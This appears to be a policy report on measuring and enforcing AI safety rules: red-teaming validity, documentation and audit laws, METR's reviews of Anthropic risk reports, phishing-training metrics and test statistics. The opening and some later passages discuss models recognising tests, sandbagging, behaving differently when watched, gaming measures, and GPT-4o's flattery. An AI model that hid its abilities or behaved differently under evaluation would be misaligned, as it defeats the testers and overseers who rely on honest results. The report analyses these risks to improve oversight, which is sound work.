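Red-teaming relies on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. A capable model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial setting or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and act differently. It might behave more safely than usual, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave worse than usual if it treats the situation as fictional.

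A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model causes harm in a share *p* of risky situations in ordinary use. Suppose also that it recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves safely in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Testers will then observe a failure rate of

(1 − *q*) × *p*

If the true failure rate is 5% and the model recognises 60% of the tests, the observed rate will be only 2%. If it recognises every test, testers will observe no failures, whatever the true rate. The developer usually does not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so it cannot correct the result. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 2% more precisely, but would not bring it closer to 5%.

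Under the Code, a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated is a possible source of systemic risk, and companies must use up-to-date techniques to minimise deception during tests. Evaluations must also have what the Code calls external validity, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Companies can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, using varied test environments, and comparing test results with what they observe after release.

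Giving an agent working software and outside connections makes a test more realistic and harder to recognise, but it also makes an escape more dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Developers therefore have to balance realism against containment, and a rule that demanded only one could make testing uninformative or unsafe.

Recognizing the test is less of a problem in phishing simulations than in red-teaming, because an employee who spots a simulated phishing message has usually shown the skill the test is meant to measure. A model that spots a red-teaming test may have shown only that it can tell when it is being tested.

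### How far the phishing comparison holds

Red teams consist largely of people whose job is to find faults, unlike the San Diego hospital staff, many of whom closed their security training lessons almost immediately. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the main weakness of an expert team, though it may still affect crowdworkers with half an hour to spare.

A good red-team report, unlike a training completion log, identifies a particular fault that the developer can address by changing the model or adding a filter. That change can reach every user of the product, whereas an employer has to train each employee separately and train replacements when people leave.

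Testing whether the fix worked is also much easier with AI models. Mandates left phishing researchers short of untrained control groups, but a developer can run the same tests on a model with and without a safeguard. The Code already requires signatories to report a similar comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. Such comparisons measure a safeguard's effect under test conditions, and models may still recognize that they are being tested, but this is a better starting point than most employers have.

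The comparison holds better for the incentives around red-teaming. A company can satisfy a duty to test by choosing a narrow threat, and a duty to document by describing that test in full. It can then point to its red-team report after an incident, much as security managers can point to a completed course after a breach. The most likely failures are in the scope of the exercise and in the follow-up, and an inspector who checked only that the exercise had taken place would miss both.

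### The case for a duty without a pass mark

In all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic evaluations seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore support its use, but warn that treating it as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". A duty to look for faults has some value even if the law sets no limit on how many are acceptable, provided that the developer fixes the faults it finds.

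A fixed pass mark might also do harm now. Developers and researchers do not agree on how to run the tests, so two companies could get different scores for equally dangerous models. A company under pressure to meet the mark could choose easier tests or train its model to do well on the known ones. A rule that requires companies to test thoroughly and explain their decisions leaves room for methods to improve, but regulators would also have to read and challenge the explanations.

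Without a legal requirement, careful developers would bear red-teaming costs that careless rivals could avoid. External red-teaming had wide support among specialists early on. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents from AI laboratories, academia and civil society agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Agreeing in a survey is easier than postponing a launch, and a legal requirement is one way to turn such support into practice.

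Experts also consider such measures practical. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists, mostly from academia and non-profits. At least 91% judged each proposed measure technically feasible, including third-party audits before release. Respondents rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective measures. These are opinions about what would work, and only 7.9% of the respondents came from industry.

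Red-teaming records can also count against a company. A training log mostly helps the employer that keeps it, but a red-teaming report of a serious fault makes it harder for a developer that releases the model anyway to plead ignorance. This gives companies a reason to fix faults, but also to avoid looking too hard for them. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may discourage people from sharing what they find.

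The Code's requirements for outside evaluators, skilled testers and adequate time make it harder for a company to avoid finding faults. They work only if someone checks how the company chose which threat to test, what access it gave the testers and how it responded to their findings. The AI Office has the power to ask companies about this, but it needs people who could have run the exercise themselves to judge the answers, and its evaluation unit began with 36 staff.

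## Mandatory documentation and audits of AI systems

Documentation rules require AI developers to keep records of their systems, and audit rules require someone else to check them. An inspector who wants to know which threats a developer left out of its red-team exercise has to start with those records. Unlike a log of completed security awareness training, a technical file can contain test results that reflect badly on the company that wrote it. How much these rules protect the public depends on who may read the file and what they can compare it with.

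### What companies must write and who reads it

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must prepare technical documentation before selling it. The documentation covers the system's purpose and design, the training data, the tests and their results, and the arrangements for human oversight. The company must keep it for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. For most systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, the company checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, so customers may be using the product before anyone outside the company has reviewed the documentation.

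The EU's Code of Practice supplies developers of general-purpose models with a Model Documentation Form. It covers details such as the model's size and architecture, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The form shows which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities, or for companies that build the model into their own products. Authorities have to request their items. The public receives only a summary of the training content, which the AI Act requires separately, unless the developer chooses to publish more.

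California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

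SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company can be penalized for breaking a commitment that was more detailed than the law required. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

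New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, it takes effect in January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

| Rule | Main documents | Readers |
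|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | National authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model Documentation Form | Authorities, on request; companies that build on the model |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services |
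| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports | The public; state officials |

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's documentation duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which also softened the AI literacy duty, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

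One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaves European standards bodies to decide what a company should measure and how. Without a standard, two makers of applicant-ranking software could each document appropriate accuracy using entirely different tests, and an official would have no agreed basis for rejecting either company's documentation.

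The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were finished. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The delay means companies don't have to prepare documentation before they know what it must contain, but job applicants wrongly rejected by a hiring system must wait another 16 months for protection.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

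New York City began requiring audits in July 2023 without waiting for a standard. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divide it by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer whose tool scored 0.4 would comply by publishing the figure, though it might still face a claim under other laws.

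*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what it had missed.

It found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Students who could not find a report typically clicked through well over a dozen pages before giving up. None of the published reports gave applicants enough information to decide whether to apply.

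Wright and colleagues show why the 5% rate doesn't prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers could license the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how they describe their decisions. According to SHRM, the human resources association, the first version of the law covered most such tools, but the city narrowed it late in the drafting.

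An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document breaks the law. The law created no central register where they could check. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

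The audits that employers published were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry reported that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld unfavourable results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so. Publishing a poor ratio would give plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

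The sample came largely from firms that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students searched only months after enforcement began. Employers could also comply by sending notices directly to applicants, where the students would not have seen them. The 5% figure may therefore not represent employers in general or later years, but a missing audit would be hard to interpret in any sample.

The state's financial watchdog, the Comptroller, later examined the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. Enforcement depended on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so those complaints never reached the agency. The agency had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while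 the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Those 17 are only potential violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in judgment. According to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Local Law 144 shows that a documentation rule can fail at every stage. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, those with bad results have a reason not to publish them, and the inspector may not read the published audits closely. Even if the law were perfectly enforced, the harm would not be measured. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or just made it harder to see.

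### What a transparency score measures

Developers of large models also disclose information unevenly. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

The average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, so the lower average does not mean that every company became more secretive.

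Developers earn credit on the index for disclosing a fact, whatever the fact is. A developer that published a full account of weak safeguards would score higher than one that kept quiet about strong ones. The score therefore reflects how much outsiders can check. Even when it is high, someone who knows enough to notice what is wrong still has to do the checking.

### Checking a risk report from the inside

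Anthropic publishes long reports on the catastrophic risks its models pose, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of them with access to unpublished material.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

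METR assessed both whether the company's conclusion was right and whether the company had shown it to be right, two questions that a completion log never separates. A company can be right by luck, and if it reasons the same way about the next model, it may be wrong. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether Anthropic was justified in leaving unpublished evidence out of the report.

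The next report, published in August, is 186 pages long, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a chain of numbered claims about whether models might secretly work against the company, followed by a section on how the argument could fail. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous use. Regulators and critics could hardly have found that gap from outside.

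The public version was less frank than the private one about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

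The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, which is below 2, but it left out the company's own doubt. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

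METR published its own measurement the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

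The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A composite of many benchmarks gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that a carefully worded sentence had reassured readers more than Anthropic's own evidence supported, but given this uncertainty, it did not show that the sentence was plainly false. Only someone who could see both versions could have made this finding, which METR published almost twelve weeks after the report.

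### The terms on which evaluators work

METR's position inside Anthropic has changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under older terms. The reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company looked over the text. But readers have to rely partly on Anthropic's restraint, because the terms did not guarantee the review's independence.

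In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators should not hold shares in Anthropic. The company is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

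Anthropic had a wider right to redact the two reviews of 5 November, and could remove any information that was not already public. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair concern, and METR could at least point out where a removal affected its conclusions. But nobody else can repeat its reasoning, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

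In November 2026, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank cannot remove its examiners, but Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that it acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same building. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

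Gyges wrote in September, before the terms came out, and the terms answer only part of this criticism. A ban on vetoes protects a report that METR has already written, but it does not guarantee that the company will invite METR back. However, METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in the same year, which is evidence against its being a captive reviewer. It may still be gentler than a reviewer with no relationship to the company, and outsiders cannot tell from the published reviews.

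Reviewers also need skill, not just access. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and noted the need for repeatable tests. New York's enforcement agency had access to 32 published bias audits but missed most of the potential problems in them.

### What an auditor can confirm before a standard exists

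Outside checks on AI companies are about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would check against are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

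A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts comply with published accounting rules. AI safety has no equivalent rules yet, but an auditor could already check whether a company follows its own written framework. If the framework requires a named manager to approve each release, the auditor can ask for the approvals and check their dates. The auditor could also check that published figures match internal ones, which would catch errors such as a miscounted survey answer.

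An auditor with enough expertise can also give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. METR does this, using criteria it had to choose for itself. Another auditor could apply different criteria to the same evidence and disagree, and readers would have no agreed test for deciding which auditor was right.

No auditor can yet certify that a model is acceptably safe, because nobody with authority has defined what that means. The January standards may not fill this gap, because a company could follow all of its internal controls, the procedures it uses to supervise itself, and still release a dangerous model. A headline saying that a developer "passed its safety audit" could therefore mean very little, but companies will have good reason to describe their audits that way.

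Hiring auditors first could also influence the standards. If the first audits consist of interviews and document checks, the people drafting the rules may treat that as normal practice, much as American judges came to treat employers' own procedures as evidence of compliance with discrimination law. But the drafters could instead learn from the early audits which questions companies struggle to answer. They are better off with some experience of audits than with none, provided that the auditors report what they could not establish.

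### The case for written duties

Defenders of mandatory documentation make a good argument that once a company has written down a promise, other people can hold it to that promise. This gives documentation value even though it can look like the weakest kind of safety rule, since a company can write a perfect description of a dangerous product.

Anthropic's safety policy, for example, set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as observed or expected progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. In early November, the company told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the definition with METR's assessment and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment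 and saw only the public version. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Nobody has shown that Cotra's argument changed the filing. But without a written threshold there would have been nothing to argue about, and the company could have kept describing the acceleration as significant. SB 53 gives such commitments legal force in California by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework.

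Written records are also evidence for courts. Employers would have little reason to hide their Local Law 144 bias audits if the figures could not hurt them in a lawsuit. Unpublished records may still come out later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report but wants Congress to demand the full version, which is possible only because that version exists.

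Having to document a system can change what a company does before anyone reads the document. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers stop and discuss what their hiring tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That may not have helped applicants. The human recruiters who took over may be more biased than the software, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

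Documentation has one clear advantage over security training, which is that a risk report, unlike a training record, contains claims that a second reader can test and find inadequate, as METR did in May and again in November. Documentation most resembles security training when nobody does that second reading. Much of the EU's technical documentation will stay in company files unless an authority asks for it. If an official then checks only that each heading has some text under it, the audit will be much like a security auditor's check of a training completion log.

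Publishing an audit makes a second reading more likely, because anyone can read it, not just officials. One New York employer took down a bias audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups, but other people had already archived a copy.

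## Measuring whether a safety requirement works

Phishing programmes measured how people behave, which most AI rules still don't do. Security teams could see who clicked on each simulated message, so they didn't have to rely on completion logs. They could still draw the wrong conclusion, because the share of people who click depends heavily on the message.

### How easier messages can look like better training

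The ten lures in the San Diego trial fooled very different shares of recipients. Ho and colleagues report that 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password alert and 30.8% on a fake vacation policy. Even lures on similar subjects differed. A message about open enrolment, when employees choose their benefits, fooled only 7.6%.

Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees runs one test in spring and another in autumn. Its staff learn nothing in between and respond to each lure exactly as the San Diego staff did.

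| Test | Lure | Recipients | Failure rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Vacation policy | 500 | 30.80% | 154 |
| Spring | Traffic ticket | 500 | 18.60% | 93 |
| Autumn | Open enrolment | 500 | 7.62% | 38 |
| Autumn | Login account | 500 | 1.85% | 9 |

The failure rate falls from 24.7% to 4.7% only because the firm sent easier messages. Replacing vacation messages with login alerts in 6% of the mailing would lower the rate by about 1.7 points, as much as the lessons achieved in San Diego, so even a small change in the messages could look like a real training effect.

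Vendors' figures are open to the same doubt. KnowBe4 (2026) announced in July that the share of employees likely to fall for phishing dropped from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year, based on 42 million simulations at 64,000 organisations. It called this a 79% reduction, although the two rates imply 87%. The announcement does not mention an untrained control group or the difficulty of the messages. Training may have caused some of the fall, but the figures cannot show how much.

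Failure rates can also fall because people are not reading their email, since an employee who never sees a message counts as having passed the test. In the year-long study by Tóth and colleagues, the lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when the companies had a compulsory holiday period and almost everyone was away for one week. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, recipients opened only about 35% of the messages in campaigns that tracked opening. Some security programs can raise the failure rate because they follow links to check them. Ho and colleagues had to remove clicks that came from Microsoft's systems.

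### Rating the difficulty of a message

Security chiefs who have to defend a training budget worry when click rates in phishing tests are high or erratic. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argued in *A Phish Scale* that these chiefs should expect the rates to vary with the difficulty of the message. Their agency, NIST, warns in *The Phish Scale* that low click rates can create "a false sense of security" if the messages were too easy or resembled an earlier test.

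The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the current two-part method in full. In the first part, a rater counts every instance of 23 kinds of cue that might give the message away, including spelling mistakes, a disguised link, a generic greeting and time pressure. Up to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

The rater then scores premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8. The first four are whether the message imitates a workplace process, is relevant to people's jobs, matches current events, and seems risky to ignore. The rater adds these four scores and subtracts the fifth, which is for how much relevant training or warning the recipients have had. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

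| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Least to moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

A message about a fake vacation policy might contain six cues and score 8, 6, 4 and 4 on the first four elements and 2 for training. Its alignment would be 8 + 6 + 4 + 4 − 2 = 20, which is strong, and it would rate as very difficult.

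Rozema and Davis used the scale in their trial at the financial technology firm. The click rate was 7.0% for messages they classed as easy, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Difficulty affected the click rate far more than training, which made no significant difference. They point out that a firm with a target click rate of, say, 2% could reach it by choosing easy lures.

Their result is weaker evidence for NIST's scale than it appears, because their labels do not always follow NIST's matrix. None of the 18 templates they list has fewer than 13 cues. Based on their published scores, the matrix would rate only two templates as very difficult (a notice about an undelivered email and a request from the marketing department), but they labelled both easy. Their experts' judgement predicted clicks, but the study does not show that the official scoring would have predicted them equally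 well.

The fifth element also causes a problem when a firm uses the scale to evaluate training. If the training raises that element's score from 0 to 8, a message's alignment drops from 20 to 12, or from strong to medium, even if nobody learned anything. A firm comparing results before and after a course should hold that element constant.

*How to Scale a Phish* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), a small study of organisations that use the scale, found that staff who run training considered it useful but saw room for improvement. Their opinions are evidence of its convenience rather than its accuracy. A randomised trial does not need ratings, and a firm that cannot run one could at least draw its messages at random from a fixed pool every quarter.

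### Reporting before the first click

A failure rate measures each employee's risk separately, but one employee's report can protect everyone else. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the trial.

Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it. They expect at least one report within five minutes "with high probability". If people report independently, the chance of a report that early is about 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25, so their estimate is optimistic if only 8 people report.

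Reports also have to be accurate enough for the IT department to handle. In the trial, 68% were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. An automatic filter handled most reports, leaving staff about 1.5 emails a day to check in a company where more than 21,000 people had the reporting button. In the trial's last five months, employees' reports pointed to 252 large, real phishing campaigns.

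Rozema and Davis used this to measure the whole organisation. They subtracted the time of the first report from the time of the first click, so a positive number meant the security team had a warning before anyone clicked. Of the 17 messages that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked, and the median lead was 0.4 hours (24 minutes).

Nine out of 17 is roughly what chance would produce. Employees at the firm reported about as often as they clicked (9.6% and 10.4%), so if they did both equally quickly, a report would come first about 48% of the time. The measure also leaves out messages that someone reported and nobody clicked, which is the best possible result. A warning helps only if the security team acts on it, so a more useful figure would be the share of clicks that happen before the team can remove the message from other people's inboxes.

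An employer could also game the measure by asking one person to report every simulated message immediately. The measure would reveal little about an attack on a single executive, since nobody else would receive the message.

Different measures can support opposite conclusions. Hydari and colleagues defined "safe handling" as reporting a message without clicking on it. In their preferred model, later clicking rose by 7.1 percentage points and safe handling rose by 0.8 points. Both can rise because fewer people ignore the message. A security team would conclude that the experience did harm if it tracked only clicks, but that it helped if it tracked only safe handling.

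### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. People now usually put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways this can happen. Three problems matter most for safety rules, and each had a clear AI example in 2025.

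One is choosing easy tests or favourable results, as the firm with the login alerts did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a related mistake to picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will not be the best players. In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on a public chatbot ranking before it launched Llama 4. Developers could choose which scores to publish. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. The ranking's operator disputed the paper's analysis.

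Training to the test is a different problem, because it changes the system instead of the selection. For the same ranking, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public, which ranked much lower when the site tested it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains how this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a developer who rewards length will get longer answers that are no better.

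A proxy can also stop tracking harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. User approval had been a reasonable measure of helpfulness, but it became less reliable once the model was trained to increase it.

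*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when this becomes dangerous, using a simple model:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Suppose a measured score *M* is the sum of *G*, the quality the regulator cares about, and *ξ*, the measurement error. If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a system that scores ten points above average is really about five points better than average. The score exaggerates the system's quality, but a higher score still indicates a better system. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, however, the very highest scores are mostly error, and among them a higher score can indicate a worse system. A regulator who sees an exceptionally good safety score should therefore check the test before crediting the developer.

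AI systems can also exploit a measure deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this as a future problem in 2022, because the models in its experiments were too weak to do it. Developers can no longer assume that their models are too weak, since capable models may recognise a test and behave differently.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial that is too small can miss a real effect, even if its measure is sound. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Before the San Diego trial, the researchers calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for 90% power to detect a five-point difference in failure rates, with a 5% risk of finding a difference if there was none.

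A standard approximation for the size of each group is

*n* ≈ 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, *d* is the difference between them, and 10.5 reflects the chosen power and false-alarm risk. For rates of 50% and 45%, the formula gives about 2,090 people, close to the researchers' figure. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

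The San Diego study found a benefit of only 1.7 percentage points, from a starting rate of almost 14%. Detecting a difference that small in a single round of messages would take about 8,200 people per group. The study had about 3,950 per group, but the researchers could combine four training groups and several months of tests.

A firm with 200 employees is too small to run a useful trial of its own. If it trained half of them and sent everyone one message, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about plus or minus nine percentage points. If a rule made every small firm prove the effect of its own course, the results would be mostly random. A regulator or insurer could instead run one trial across many firms and share the results with all of them.

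### What 300 clean tests prove

When a safety test finds no failures, AI developers often have to ask how high the true failure rate could still be. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Failure rates above that limit would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time.

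Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times and sees no harmful answers. The upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is then 3/300, or 1%. If people use the model ten million times a day, there could be as many as 100,000 harmful answers daily within that limit. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To support a claim of no more than one harmful answer a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests.

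Even the 1% limit depends on two assumptions, that the tests are independent and that they represent real use. Adversarial tests usually break both. Testers often try many versions of one trick, and if the model resists the first version it will probably resist the rest. If the 300 tests were really 30 versions each of ten tricks, they might be worth little more than ten independent tests. The upper limit would then be about 26%. (The exact calculation is better here, since the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

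Red-teamers choose prompts to cause failures rather than sampling them at random from a day's traffic, so their failure rate may be much higher than ordinary users would see. But a determined attacker may be more skilled than the red-teamers and can reuse any method that works. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the risk, because the attacker will avoid the prompts that the model handles safely.

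A developer who fixes failures and repeats the same 300 tests until all are clean has fitted the system to those tests. The rule of three applies only to fresh tests that played no part in the repairs.

### Measures for AI rules

No single measure suits every AI rule. Five candidate measures differ in how closely they track harm, what they cost and how easily a company could manipulate them.

| Measure | Validity | Cost | Ease of gaming |
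|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | High for common harms, if reporting is complete | Low to collect, high to investigate | Easy: report less, or call incidents minor |
| Expert hours needed to defeat a safeguard | Good for deliberate misuse | High | Moderate: hire weak testers or limit their access |
| Hidden tests | Good if they resemble real use | High, since they need renewing | Hard until the questions leak |
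| Operators' error detection | Good for human oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate: plant obvious errors or warn staff |
| Time to repair | Limited to known faults | Low | Easy: start the clock late or close cases early |

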